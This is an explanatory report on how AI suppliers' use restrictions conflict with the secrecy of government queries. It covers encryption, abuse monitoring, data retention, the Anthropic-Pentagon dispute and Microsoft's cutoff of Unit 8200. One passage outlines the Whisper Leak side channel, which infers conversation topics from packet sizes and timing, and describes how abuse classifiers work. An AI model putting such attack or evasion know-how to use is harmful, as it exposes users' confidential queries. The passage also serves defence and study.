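# Use restrictions and query confidentiality when states use AI models hosted abroad

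## Why do limits on use conflict with the secrecy of government queries?

Governments use large language models, AI systems that respond to written requests, to draft documents, analyse records, write software and support research. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the most capable models, so most governments can use one only as a foreign customer. Their officials' questions go to computers that the company or its contractors run. The company, or supplier, forbids some uses of its model, such as weapons development or mass surveillance, and wants to know if a customer breaks the rules. The customer government, or recipient state, does not want foreigners to read what its officials ask. These aims conflict because the usual way to detect a forbidden use is to examine the questions and answers.

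Suppliers sell access in this form partly because of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The largest models have several hundred billion to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without the supplier and outside its rules. With hosted access, the weights stay where the supplier controls them, and only questions and answers pass between supplier and customer.

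Few states can build an equally good substitute. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, writes that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. Many governments are trying anyway. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted roughly 40 government-backed national AI projects in 2024 and nearly 130, in more than 50 countries, by January 2026. Their motives, he writes, include keeping sensitive data under domestic jurisdiction and limiting exposure to foreign legal orders.

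Other states restrict what their staff may send abroad. On 26 October 2026 the Swedish government barred employees from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude over concerns about data processing, as Euronews reported in *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reports in *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026) that staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot under a special agreement between Microsoft and the government, and that a limited number may use ChatGPT and Claude through a purpose-built platform. Microsoft is also American, so Sweden still relies on a foreign supplier but has changed the terms on which its queries leave the government.

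### The path of a query

A hypothetical country has one national access agreement with a foreign supplier, covering both its health ministry and its defence ministry. A scientist at the health ministry asks the model how a respiratory virus might change so that antibodies from the current vaccine no longer stop it, and attaches a file of unpublished laboratory results. People planning next year's vaccine need this information, but so would anyone who wanted a weapon that works against a vaccinated population. The question, the attached file and the model's answer together make up one query.

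The scientist and the ministry's technical staff can read the query on the ministry's own computer. Before it leaves, software encrypts it with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protection for web traffic. The computers at each end of the connection agree on a secret key, so anyone on the route between them, such as an internet provider or an intelligence service tapping a cable, sees only scrambled data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or later for this stage.

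TLS encryption hides the content of a message but not its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a small constant. Models also produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each piece as soon as it is ready, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets form a pattern. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, measured how well that pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They put 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 models, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to separate the two groups using only packet sizes and timing. They projected that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic, an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models.

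The companies have since narrowed this gap. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) cautions that the projections rest on limited test data, and reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI have deployed protections. One of these adds text of random length to each piece of the answer, which on Microsoft's cloud reduced the attack's effectiveness to a level that the company no longer considers a practical risk. But *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes conditions under which information still leaks, and extends the attack to guessing what task a group of cooperating AI agents is carrying out. An outsider on the network therefore cannot read the health ministry's question about the virus but may, if the service is poorly protected, learn that somebody there is asking about disease.

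The query becomes readable again at the supplier's end. *Your data*, OpenAI's guide for software customers, states that the company uses the network company Cloudflare for its US and European regional services so that decryption takes place inside the chosen region. A contractor's machines may thus handle readable text before the model does. Present methods require decryption because the computer produces an answer by multiplying and adding values that represent the question and the model's weights, and it needs direct access to both. Some techniques can calculate on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

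While the query sits decrypted in a server's memory, the operating system, the hypervisor (which divides one physical machine among several customers) and the cloud company's administrative tools can all reach it, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1. Where the supplier rents its servers, two companies are involved, and *Confidential Prompting* (2024) treats both the cloud provider and the model's provider as parties who might see a user's prompt. Company rules may forbid staff to look, but staff remain technically able to do so unless special hardware prevents it, which is the aim of confidential computing.

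A safety classifier is an automated system that labels queries as possible misuse. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how this works for the OpenAI models on its cloud. Classifiers look for categories of harmful content in questions and answers and assign each a severity. A second system scores the customer's behaviour over time, giving more weight to frequent or severe hits and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. Another AI model may then review flagged material. If the confidence of that review is too low, authorised Microsoft employees may read the material on secured workstations with a manager's approval. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to have human review removed, though Microsoft notes that detection may then be less accurate.

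The model then computes the answer. If it uses outside tools to do so, it may send them parts of the query. OpenAI warns that data sent to a third party's service falls under that party's retention rules.

Suppliers may keep queries after answering them. By default, OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a policy of keeping queries to the company's most capable models for at least 30 days by default, on the ground that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Encrypting the stored log protects it from someone who steals the disk, but not from a supplier who holds the key. Some customers can obtain zero data retention, a promise that the supplier will not keep queries after answering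 them. Anthropic currently offers this to eligible organisations for some of its most capable models as a temporary arrangement.

Even a deleted query leaves metadata, such as which account sent it, when it was sent, how long it was and which tools the model called. OpenAI promises to keep customer content in a chosen region, but the promise does not cover account details, usage statistics or billing information, which it classes as "system data". The supplier may therefore know that the health ministry's account sent forty long requests on a Sunday night, even if it holds no copy of the question about the virus.

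### What lawful queries give away

A government that breaks no rule still has reasons to keep its queries from foreign readers. A trade ministry that asks for the best reply if the other side rejects its opening tariff has revealed its fallback position. A security team that pastes in faulty code from a state network has exposed a flaw that attackers can use until it is fixed. When an intelligence service asks for background on a minor official abroad, that official's government can learn from the name alone whom the service is watching. Tax and health departments work with citizens' records, which stay sensitive for those citizens' lifetimes.

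Questions that are harmless individually can also reveal a government's intentions when taken together. Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, gives the example of a senior official in India's defence ministry who repeatedly uses a model to research hypersonic missiles. Any journalist might ask each question, but the series, tied to that official's account, suggests what the ministry is considering buying or building. Vision IAS's *Red flags in Govt* (2025), a summary of the Indian debate for civil-service candidates, describes the same concern that AI systems could infer strategic intentions from prompts and map the priorities and weaknesses of senior officials.

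Suppliers also want to see the series of queries. OpenAI, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), wrote that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and that bad actors may disguise threats as routine research. A single question about antibodies reveals little about the person who asked it, but fifty from the same laboratory would reveal a good deal, both to a supplier looking for a weapons programme and to a foreign intelligence service interested in the country's defences. A compromise in which the supplier reads only a little is therefore hard to strike, because what a government could safely show is often not enough to judge by.

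### The supplier and its government

The company that supplies a model and the government with jurisdiction over it (the supplier state) are separate parties and can want different things, although recipient states often speak of "the Americans" or "the Chinese" as if the two were one. The supplier wants customers, and wants to avoid a disaster or scandal involving its model. The supplier state has armed forces, intelligence services and a foreign policy.

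A company's use restrictions can be tighter than its own government wants. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, and threatened to compel the company or label it a supply-chain risk. Froman recounts that Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals, including those in allied institutions, from its two most capable models after a report that somebody had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable but complied by switching the models off for everybody, and the government later reversed the order. A supplier can also restrict a foreign government without an American order, and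 Chavez cites the limits SpaceX placed on Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service.

The recipient state's health ministry might believe a supplier's privacy policy and still worry about what a court or an intelligence agency in the supplier's country could demand. The supplier has a similar problem, since the recipient's officials who sign an access agreement may not know, or may not say, how another part of their government uses the model.

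### Two tests, and why promises fail them

Each side's demand can take the form of a test that an arrangement either passes or fails.

- **The supplier's test:** a serious forbidden use would probably be noticed and could then be stopped.
- **The recipient's test:** no foreign person or authority can obtain the content of the state's queries, even by legal order.

The supplier's test tolerates some error. It covers only serious misuse and requires only that detection be probable, so an arrangement that missed an occasional breach could still pass. But it also requires that someone be able to act on an alarm, so detection alone is not enough. The recipient's test is stricter. It concerns what foreigners *can* obtain, whatever they choose to do, and it counts the supplier's own employees as foreigners. It covers only content, so an arrangement could pass while leaving metadata exposed, which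 some defence and intelligence agencies would find too lenient. The tests do not contradict each other as worded, because the supplier needs to learn only that a serious breach is under way, not everything a ministry asked.

A recipient state's promise to respect the use restrictions does not pass the supplier's test on its own, because the promise gives the supplier no way to notice a violation. A state with a secret weapons programme would sign as readily as one without, and the supplier's power to suspend service is of no use if it does not know when to use it. Suppliers already rely on such promises to some extent. OpenAI, for example, makes customers whose content it leaves out of its logs responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, although automated checks on individual queries continue.

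A supplier's promise not to read or keep queries has different weaknesses. The recipient cannot observe the deletion because it happens on someone else's machines. The promise may also have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, and under one of the replacement arrangements its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. The most serious weakness is that a company cannot bind its government. Chavez writes that when the US government orders disclosure, the provider's contracts and goodwill have to yield to the law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that providers under US jurisdiction control anywhere in the world. Zero data retention reduces the exposure because a supplier cannot hand over past queries it has not kept, but future queries will still pass through its servers in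 readable form.

Better labelling of accounts would not make either promise possible to keep. If the defence ministry sent the same question about the virus and the vaccine, the supplier might find it more suspicious because of the account it came from. But the work may be entirely legitimate, since armies vaccinate their soldiers and run laboratories to protect them. A weapons programme could also use a health ministry account. To tell the cases apart, the supplier would want to read the neighbouring queries to see whether they concern clinical trials or ways of spreading the virus. Those same queries would reveal to a foreign reader which diseases the country's army is not protected against. Because one agreement covers both ministries, a supplier that suspended it on a mistaken suspicion about the soldiers' vaccine would also halt the health ministry's work on the vaccine for everyone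 else.

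## Which government uses do suppliers forbid?

Suppliers publish lists of forbidden uses, and a government that buys access on ordinary terms accepts the same list as any other customer. The lists differ most on weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids designing weapons and writing software to aim or fire them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids developing, buying or using weapons. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services have no clause on weapons, but their broader language about violence or harm might cover some military work.

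| Supplier | Weapons | Surveillance | Cyber operations | Exceptions open to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Forbids designing, making, testing or operating them, including software for targeting | Forbids tracking people or their property without consent, facial recognition and predictive policing | Forbids probing or entering systems without the owner's permission | Contracts that fit the limits to a government's mission and legal powers |
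| OpenAI | Forbids development, procurement and use | Forbids unauthorised monitoring and profiling, and live biometric identification in public places | Forbids breaching or damaging another's system | Approval case by case |
| Google | No clause; forbids facilitating violence | Forbids tracking or monitoring people without consent | Forbids malware and disruption of others' infrastructure | Possible where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |
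| Microsoft | No clause; forbids any use that can inflict harm | Forbids unlawful surveillance, and persistent tracking without consent | Forbids support for unlawful attacks and malware | Some inferences about people, for government bodies under independent courts |

Google's separate policy for cloud customers mentions weapons only in its rules for Google Maps, and only in connection with uses that would probably break the law. A defence ministry that wanted to use Google's models to help design a lawful artillery shell would have to work out whether that counts as facilitating violence, a phrase the policy does not define.

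OpenAI requires advance approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use, and each approval covers only the named partner, use and conditions. Anthropic's public policy has no such general requirement. Instead, the company negotiates contracts with some government customers, a practice it announced for selected agencies in June 2024. Microsoft makes an exception that lets a government body infer sensitive information about people without their consent if it acts lawfully, under judicial oversight, in a country with fair and independent courts.

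The supplier decides whether to grant most of these exceptions, and it can change its public list without its customers' agreement. Microsoft requires customers to follow the latest version of its code of conduct, and both Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules in November 2026. A state that wants stable limits needs to set them in its own contract.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its model weights, released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that forbade all military use. A month later it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the model is used for. DeepSeek could not have seen whether a government running V3 on its own computers was breaking the ban.

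### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious test of a supplier's limits came from its own government. The US Department of Defense, now styled the Department of War, first used Claude to support military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's account of a later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), reports that Anthropic loosened its terms for this work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

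In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would make the law the only limit on how it used a model. Relations between the department and Anthropic worsened over the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the part its own technology had played. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange.

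Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Over the next week the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. President Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude.

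Anthropic justifies the two limits partly on grounds of reliability. According to the California court's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the company holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans.

The department was concerned about Anthropic's control over Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to the company's ability to change the model's weights and its guardrails, the built-in limits on what it will do. He wrote that Anthropic's questions about the military operation raised doubts about whether it would disable its software. Thayer (2026) defended the government on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty when missions depend on it and it reserves control over lawful military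 uses. Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote kill switch.

The government had relied on two procurement laws, so the litigation split between two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the narrower law. She found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. She called the record behind the government's actions slim but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

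On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which covers the risk of someone manipulating a product's design or operation so that it fails. The majority held that good motives are no defence, and it gave little weight to the absence of a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version and the department cannot keep using an old one for ever. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

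Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, so it would not cover a contractor that states its restrictions openly and enforces them. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the computer industry association CCIA, also criticised the ruling for leaving contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

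The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case record *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) still listed the matter as ongoing in November.

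### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. The contract text that OpenAI released contains "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic refused. But OpenAI also announced three red lines. Its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes all three as contractual restrictions.

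The principles that OpenAI published with that statement in July are less strict on weapons than the red line suggests. They rule out systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and human-set limits. They do not require a person to approve each action, so they might allow a weapon that chooses its own targets within a set area, period and class of target.

Google's April 2026 classified contract with the Pentagon permits "any lawful government purpose" and reportedly gives the company no veto, although the parties agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms,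 according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI also supplies models for classified work, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore name nearly the same two dangers. Their terms differ over who may decide that an operation poses one of these dangers, and whether the supplier can do anything about it. Google can still decline work before it starts. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew in February, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

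Civilian agencies may get similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the US government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause under which AI companies would license their systems for any lawful government purpose. Congress could set rules for every supplier by law, but in late April Axios judged that it was far from passing limits on military AI.

### Stricter limits for foreign governments

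A foreign defence ministry that buys Google's models on the published terms may not use them to monitor people without their consent, while the Pentagon may use the same models for any lawful purpose. A supplier can thus hold other states to limits that its own government has rejected. Microsoft enforced such limits in 2025, when it cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

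OpenAI's principles give the United States a distinctive role because the company operates under American law and institutions. The company expects to favour key US allies and partners next, but it will also weigh how democratic a state is, how well it protects rights and how strong its oversight is. If a partner persistently departs from the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the arrangement.

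The limits that Washington fought over would not, as worded, stop an American agency from using the models to watch the population of a recipient state. Anthropic's covered mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's covers a government's surveillance of people within its own jurisdiction.

Supporters of unequal treatment can point out that "lawful" means different things in different countries. A contract that allows every lawful use sets no limit on a ruler who can legalise mass surveillance by decree, but it is more restrictive where courts, legislators and journalists can challenge an agency. A company also knows the institutions of its home country best, and even if its own government can overpower it, the limits it keeps elsewhere may still prevent some abuse.

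The reliability argument, however, applies equally to all states, since a model that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier will do so for any army. The democratic argument does not favour the United States over other democracies either. OpenAI writes that accountable governments should make the hard choices about force and privacy, so a Swedish or Indian voter could fairly ask why a company in San Francisco should review their government's choices. Bargaining power explains part of the difference in treatment, because few foreign ministries are customers a supplier would fear losing.

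Treating governments differently by nationality is easier to defend for surveillance and policing, where the harm depends heavily on whether anyone can stop an abusive agency. Even there, checking whether a country has independent courts, as Microsoft does for one of its exceptions, fits the argument better than checking nationality. For autonomous weapons, the supplier should either apply its limit to everyone or explain why American use of the model is safe.

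A recipient state can also make the Pentagon's complaint. If the US military cannot rely on a model because its maker may alter it in the next version, a foreign ministry has at least as much reason for doubt. The ministry has less power over the maker, and the supplier state can also cut off its access, as the export-control order of June 2026 showed.

### "Military", "weapons" and "surveillance" in practice

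The wording of a use restriction largely determines which queries officials may send. A ban on military use, like the one in DeepSeek's V3 licence, covers an army's payroll and its soldiers' vaccines as well as its missiles. A supplier could check compliance fairly easily for known army accounts, because any use would be a breach, but the ban would forbid a great deal of harmless work.

Anthropic forbids weapons uses but states that its rules do not exclude any line of business as such, so an army could use Claude to plan food deliveries. Ammunition deliveries are harder to classify. Scheduling a delivery of shells involves neither designing nor firing a gun, but it might count as support for weapons use under OpenAI's list. Anthropic's policy also forbids "battlefield management", in its section on surveillance. Software that tracks enemy positions as they move and routes supply trucks around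 them could fit both that phrase and the ordinary meaning of logistics.

Rules against weapons work can also cover defensive work. Software that guides an interceptor towards an incoming missile performs targeting and fire control, both of which Anthropic's public policy forbids. The health ministry scientist who asked how a virus might escape the current vaccine faces the same difficulty. Anthropic forbids modifying, designing or testing a biological agent to adjust its resistance to medical countermeasures. Predicting a natural mutation seems to fall outside that rule. If the laboratory then builds the mutated virus to see whether a new vaccine stops it, the work comes close to what the rule literally forbids, although its purpose is to protect people. Life scientists can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards, but they have to tell a foreign company about their research.

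In border control, it is not always clear what counts as surveillance. Under Anthropic's policy, an immigration office may use Claude to recommend the outcome of an asylum claim if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant knows that AI played a part. It may not use Claude to match faces in an arrivals hall against a watch list, since the policy forbids facial recognition that tracks people without their consent. Presenting a passport hardly counts as consent if the alternative is to be turned away. The office may count crossings by month, because the policy allows aggregated analysis, but following one boat towards the coast is probably forbidden, because the ban extends to tracking a person's property.

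Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A border force in another country would face the same limits unless it negotiated an exception. OpenAI's terms would probably require the border force to seek approval before using the models for law enforcement, and to have a human review important decisions about migration.

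Anthropic's policy requires the system owner's permission for defensive security work, so a government can test its own network. The rule is harder to apply if the government's security agency wants to scan every hospital in the country for a newly discovered flaw. National law may authorise the scan even though the hospitals, which own the systems, have never agreed to it. If the agency then disables a server abroad that criminals are using to attack those hospitals, it breaks into someone else's machine for a defensive reason. Microsoft forbids support for *unlawful* attacks but does not specify which country's law applies.

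In its principles, OpenAI rejects a fixed line between offence and defence because the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. This is accurate, but it makes the rule hard to apply from a query alone. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a common email server and one who wants to exploit it may both start by asking the model to find it, and they could get the same answer. The query also may not show whether the server's owner has given permission.

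## Can a supplier enforce its limits without reading queries?

Microsoft has enforced a limit without reading customer content at least once. In September 2025 it cut off services to part of the Israeli military under its ban on mass surveillance, and it says neither its staff nor its outside investigators looked at anything the military had stored. The case mainly concerned recorded phone calls, not questions to a language model, but Microsoft was in a similar position to an AI supplier because it had banned a use and promised its customer privacy.

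### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* dates the project to a meeting in late 2021, when the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate area within Azure. Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said the archive had been used to help plan air strikes in Gaza.

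The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but they did not show how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft replied that it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

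Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. That May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. After the August article, which it said raised "additional and precise allegations", Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm.

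On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", so the obstacle he described was a promise rather than a technical barrier.

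The two reviews used similar kinds of evidence but reached opposite results. Some of the relevant figures were available before the first review ended. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that in February 2025 the Associated Press had cited internal Microsoft data showing heavy use of AI translation by the Israeli military and several Azure subscriptions tied to Unit 8200. But a large storage bill in the Netherlands could come from any big archive, and it suggested surveillance only after insiders explained what the archive held. Business records could confirm a lead, but they had not produced one in the roughly three years since the unit began storing calls on Azure.

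Microsoft may also have had reasons not to look harder. Its internal documents from 2023 projected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from the unit over five years. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what was going on, because the unit had told them it was out of server space and the files were audio. Microsoft later investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities, according to Israeli press reports summarized in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, stepped down in May 2026, and several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too.

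The second review ended without settling what the unit had stored. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and that nobody had opened the ministry's content. The company's response does not involve reading what customers store. It promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, clearer guidance for employees and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. It is also reviewing how it oversees staff who hold security clearances from governments outside the United States. These employees may know more about a customer's purpose than anyone else in the company, but secrecy rules may prevent them from telling headquarters.

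### What the cutoff stopped

By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had apparently moved much of the material. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes and left the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to the Guardian's follow-up report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army.

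Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military also continued. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who had campaigned against that business, called the decision an unprecedented win but pointed out that it covered only a small set of services to one unit. The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent the unit from using those instead.

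A later court case suggests that the cutoff had more effect than the official admitted. US prosecutors want to use six phone recordings against Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) reports that a representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, told the FBI that Microsoft had blocked Israeli authorities' access to the original recordings since September 2025. Israeli officials had claimed at the time that Unit 8200 backed up its data in advance, so the backups either missed these originals or were not available to the Shin Bet. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and the court had not ruled when the report appeared.

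The recordings also show a drawback of enforcing rules without looking at content. Microsoft could choose which subscriptions to disable, but it could not separate evidence for a criminal trial from the calls of people nobody suspected of anything. Similarly, a supplier that suspended a ministry's access to an AI model without knowing which queries broke the rules would stop the lawful ones too.

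Microsoft partly dealt with its lack of evidence by giving the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. An AI supplier could do the same when usage figures looked suspicious, without reading any queries. But this shifts the burden of proof to the recipient state. A government with an innocent but secret reason for the activity would have to explain itself to a foreign company or lose the service.

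Suspending a hosted AI model could be more effective than closing a storage account, because a ministry that loses access cannot take the model's weights with it, whereas Unit 8200 could copy its recordings. But the ministry can go to a competitor, and the supplier then loses both the customer and whatever view it had of the customer's activities. The Israeli defence ministry has reportedly shifted much of its computing to Amazon and Google and wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, warned that if such cutoffs became common, security agencies might avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He still thought companies needed to act as a check, because courts often defer to governments on national security and agencies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. The Israel Democracy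 Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argued instead that Israel should build its own capacity or at least demand firm contractual guarantees.

### What suppliers learn by reading

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on users they have banned for misuse. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025), OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Their activities included attempts by authoritarian governments to control populations or coerce other states. These reports are far more specific about users' purposes than anything Microsoft published about Unit 8200, because OpenAI and Anthropic can draw on what users typed.

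In February 2026 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents in China and abroad. OpenAI's investigators compared the tactics described in those reports with public websites and social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes online activity they found that matched some of the tactics and targeted dissidents and critics around the world. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the operation had "revealed a lot" about China's strategy, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement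 tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group whose routine office work exposed it. Its accounts invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote criticism of the United States. Their users also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which disclosed how the group tried to avoid detection. A usage log would have shown only that someone had edited a document. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published the same month, reports that the company had banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China.

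Anthropic's findings bear more directly on state surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes how the Chinese government used Claude to analyse social media posts, rate their political sensitivity and pick people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. A single religious affairs intelligence office had replaced many teams of analysts and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In June, Anthropic banned an account whose owner was building a commercial surveillance platform with Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) also covers cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups.

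These cases show that content can reveal a purpose, but they don't show how often suppliers detect misuse. A company cannot count the cases it missed, and the religious affairs office had evidently used AI long enough to reorganise its work around it. Banned users may also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of an operation, which would leave each supplier seeing only part of it.

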